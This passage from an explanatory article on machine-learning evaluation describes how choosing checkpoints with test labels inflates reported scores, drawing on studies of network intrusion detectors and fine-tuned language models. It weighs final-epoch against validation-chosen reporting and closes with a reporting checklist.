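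Researchers therefore can't treat the gap between the highest and final test scores as pure luck and subtract it. The experiments also differed in the amount of training data and in input scaling, so they don't show that the change of session caused the different results.

### Detectors chosen with their own test labels

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) read the code of nine published systems that detect intruders in a computer network from records of which programs opened which files and connections. The systems train only on normal activity and flag whatever looks unusual. Moon and colleagues found that four of them used test labels to choose what they reported. Orthrus and Velox chose the checkpoint by its test score, ThreaTrace used test precision and recall to decide which models to accept, and MAGIC set its alarm threshold from test results.

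They then trained Orthrus and Velox 40 times each on data from two hosts, CADETS and THEIA, for 12 epochs with seven saved checkpoints. Their main rule was to evaluate the final epoch, because this involves no selection. The score, attack detection precision, runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many attacks the detector finds at each level of precision.

| Host | Detector | Epoch with the best test score in each run | Epoch that was best for the other 39 runs | Final epoch | Lowest validation loss |
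|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| CADETS | Velox | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Choosing the checkpoint without test labels lowered the scores by 0.16 to 0.33, close to half in every row. There were only seven checkpoints to choose from, but an attack leaves few labelled items to score (46 on CADETS), so a single checkpoint's score is very noisy.

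The fourth column shows each run's result at the epoch that did best in the other 39 runs. These results were about as good as those at the final epoch, so most of the gain came from picking whichever checkpoint happened to score highest in each run, rather than from an earlier epoch being better across runs.

The order of the two detectors didn't change on either host. Reproducing a ranking therefore doesn't confirm the scores, which can be nearly double what they should be even when the ranking is correct. The effect was much smaller in most other set-ups. Across the 30 combinations of detector and data in the paper's main comparison, the final epoch scored lower in 26, with a median drop of 0.03.

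### Splitting the evaluation items in half

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on mathematics or common-sense questions, in 75 runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. In the typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points, which seems to leave plenty of room to gain from choosing the checkpoint well.

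They split the test items at random into halves, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing and by 0.05 points on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.34 for the latter.

On the full test set, the best checkpoint was 0.97 points ahead of the final one. If the gap were due only to luck, doubling the number of items would shrink it by a factor of √2, from 1.33 to 0.94 points, which is very close to the observed gap.

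Choosing a checkpoint on a proper validation set didn't clearly beat keeping the last one either. In 60 of the mathematics runs, with just over 300 validation examples, choosing by accuracy gained 0.01 points over the last checkpoint, and choosing by validation loss lost 0.70. Chang and colleagues then fixed their procedure in advance, trained 12 new models on common-sense questions and chose among the checkpoints with 1,024 validation questions. Choosing by accuracy gained 0.09 points, and choosing by loss lost 0.96. The intervals around the small gains include zero but don't rule out a real advantage of a few tenths of a point.

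A paper that compared its selection rule only with selection by validation loss would have found an improvement of 0.7 to 1 point. It might have credited the rule with finding better checkpoints, even though keeping the last checkpoint would have done about as well.

### The case for a final epoch fixed in advance

If the researcher fixes the length of a run beforehand, reporting its final epoch needs no held-out data and produces one test score per run. Luck still affects that score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Anyone can repeat the procedure, and every method in a comparison gets one chance.

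Reporting the final epoch avoids selecting on test accuracy only if the run length was also chosen without it. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), an audit of networks that learn to measure similarity, found that most papers in the field had no validation set and reported the best test accuracy seen during training. Other papers reported accuracy after a fixed number of updates without explaining how that number was chosen. If the researchers tried several lengths and kept the one with the best test result, the final-epoch result was still selected on test accuracy. Moon and colleagues inherited their run lengths and settings from an existing toolkit and couldn't establish how its developers had tuned them, and so they rate their own study as only partly independent of the test labels.

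Final-epoch accuracy also misleads when accuracy is still changing. For Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST networks, trained with 40% wrong labels, it was 66% at epoch 200 but would have been about 96% if they had planned only five epochs, so neither figure alone describes the method. A method that merely memorises more slowly will look better at some run lengths, but a longer run could erase its lead.

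### The case for a validation-chosen epoch

Most people who deploy a network would choose its checkpoint using whatever held-out data they have, so best-epoch test accuracy is closer than final-epoch accuracy to what they would get. Reporting the best epoch also allows each method its own training time. The chosen checkpoint's test score is not inflated as long as the test set plays no part in the choice. Its validation score is inflated, because the checkpoint was chosen for scoring highest on that data, so the validation score shouldn't be reported as the result.

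This rule can fail when the validation set is too small, which a reader can check. *TrialJev* (2026), a system that matches patients to clinical trials, used 15 patients to choose checkpoints, and in one run the validation loss fluctuated between 0.54 and 1.04 across checkpoints. The researchers kept the rule they had fixed in advance. After the main analysis, they scored a later checkpoint from each of two runs on the test set, labelled that check post hoc, and found differences of +0.3 and −0.1 points.

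The criterion used to choose a checkpoint may favour a poor network. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) chose checkpoints by calibration error alone, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On one image collection, this picked the network from step 0, before any training on the task, in 94% of runs, and its average accuracy was 2.6%. A network that guesses with very low confidence is well calibrated because it is also rarely right.

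Validation data can also lack what the test measures, as in Moon and colleagues' study, where it contained no attacks. In one experiment with simplified inputs, choosing checkpoints by validation loss gave the graph-based detector a large lead over a simpler one, but the two were nearly level at the final epoch. In six of the ten runs, this rule selected the simpler detector's first checkpoint. The simpler detector also had a coding defect in that experiment, so the result illustrates the rule's effect but is weak evidence about which design is better.

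Choosing the final checkpoint by test score inflates the reported result, even if the candidates were shortlisted on a validation set. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026) saved the 24 checkpoints with the best validation scores, ran all of them on the test set and reported the one with the highest test score. The stated reason was that validation and test accuracy sometimes differed by up to four points. Such differences are a reason to enlarge the validation set, and selecting on the test set only hides them.

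Reporting both best-epoch and final-epoch results takes one extra evaluation per run and exposes most of these problems. *CausalBind* (2026), a paper on predicting which molecules bind to a protein, uses the last checkpoint for its main results and also reports two checkpoints chosen by different validation scores. Its main comparison had the same outcome with all three. One validation-chosen checkpoint did noticeably worse on the more realistic benchmark, which results from only one checkpoint would have hidden.

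If accuracy is similar at the best and final epochs, the choice between them doesn't matter. If it is much higher at the best epoch, the method needs early stopping, and anyone using it needs a validation set. When the aim is to measure how far accuracy falls, a third column can give the peak test accuracy, as long as it is labelled as coming from an epoch chosen using the test labels.

### A reporting checklist

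The checklist combines the record that Suo and colleagues recommend with Moon and colleagues' rules for independent selection and repeated runs. The right-hand column describes an invented experiment.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | The score that chose the checkpoint, how ties were settled, and when the researchers fixed the rule | Highest validation accuracy, earliest epoch in a tie, fixed before the first test evaluation |
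| Candidate checkpoints | How many there were, at which epochs, and whether the run stopped early | All 200 epochs of a full run |
| Both scores | Test accuracy at the best epoch and at the final epoch, with the epoch numbers | 87.2% at the best epoch (between 9 and 14), 71.5% at epoch 200 |
| Test items | Their number, and how many independent sources they come from | 10,000 photographs, each of a different object |
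| Seeds | The number of runs, what changed between them, and the average and spread instead of the best run | Five runs with new initial weights, data order and wrong labels; standard deviation 0.4 points at the best epoch and 0.9 at epoch 200 |
| Who saw which labels | Every use of validation and test labels, including for tuning the learning rate, the run length and any threshold | 5,000 validation images with the same errors as the training labels chose the epoch and the learning rate; the correct test labels served only for the final scores |
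| Comparisons | Whether every method had the same rule, number of candidates and tuning effort | Yes, including the baseline that the researchers retrained |
| Saved records | Predictions or scores for each checkpoint, so that others can apply a different rule | Validation and test predictions for all 200 epochs |

When a paper doesn't document its selection procedure, Moon and colleagues mark the procedure as "not established". This is a sensible convention because it avoids both accusing the researchers of using the test labels and assuming that they didn't.
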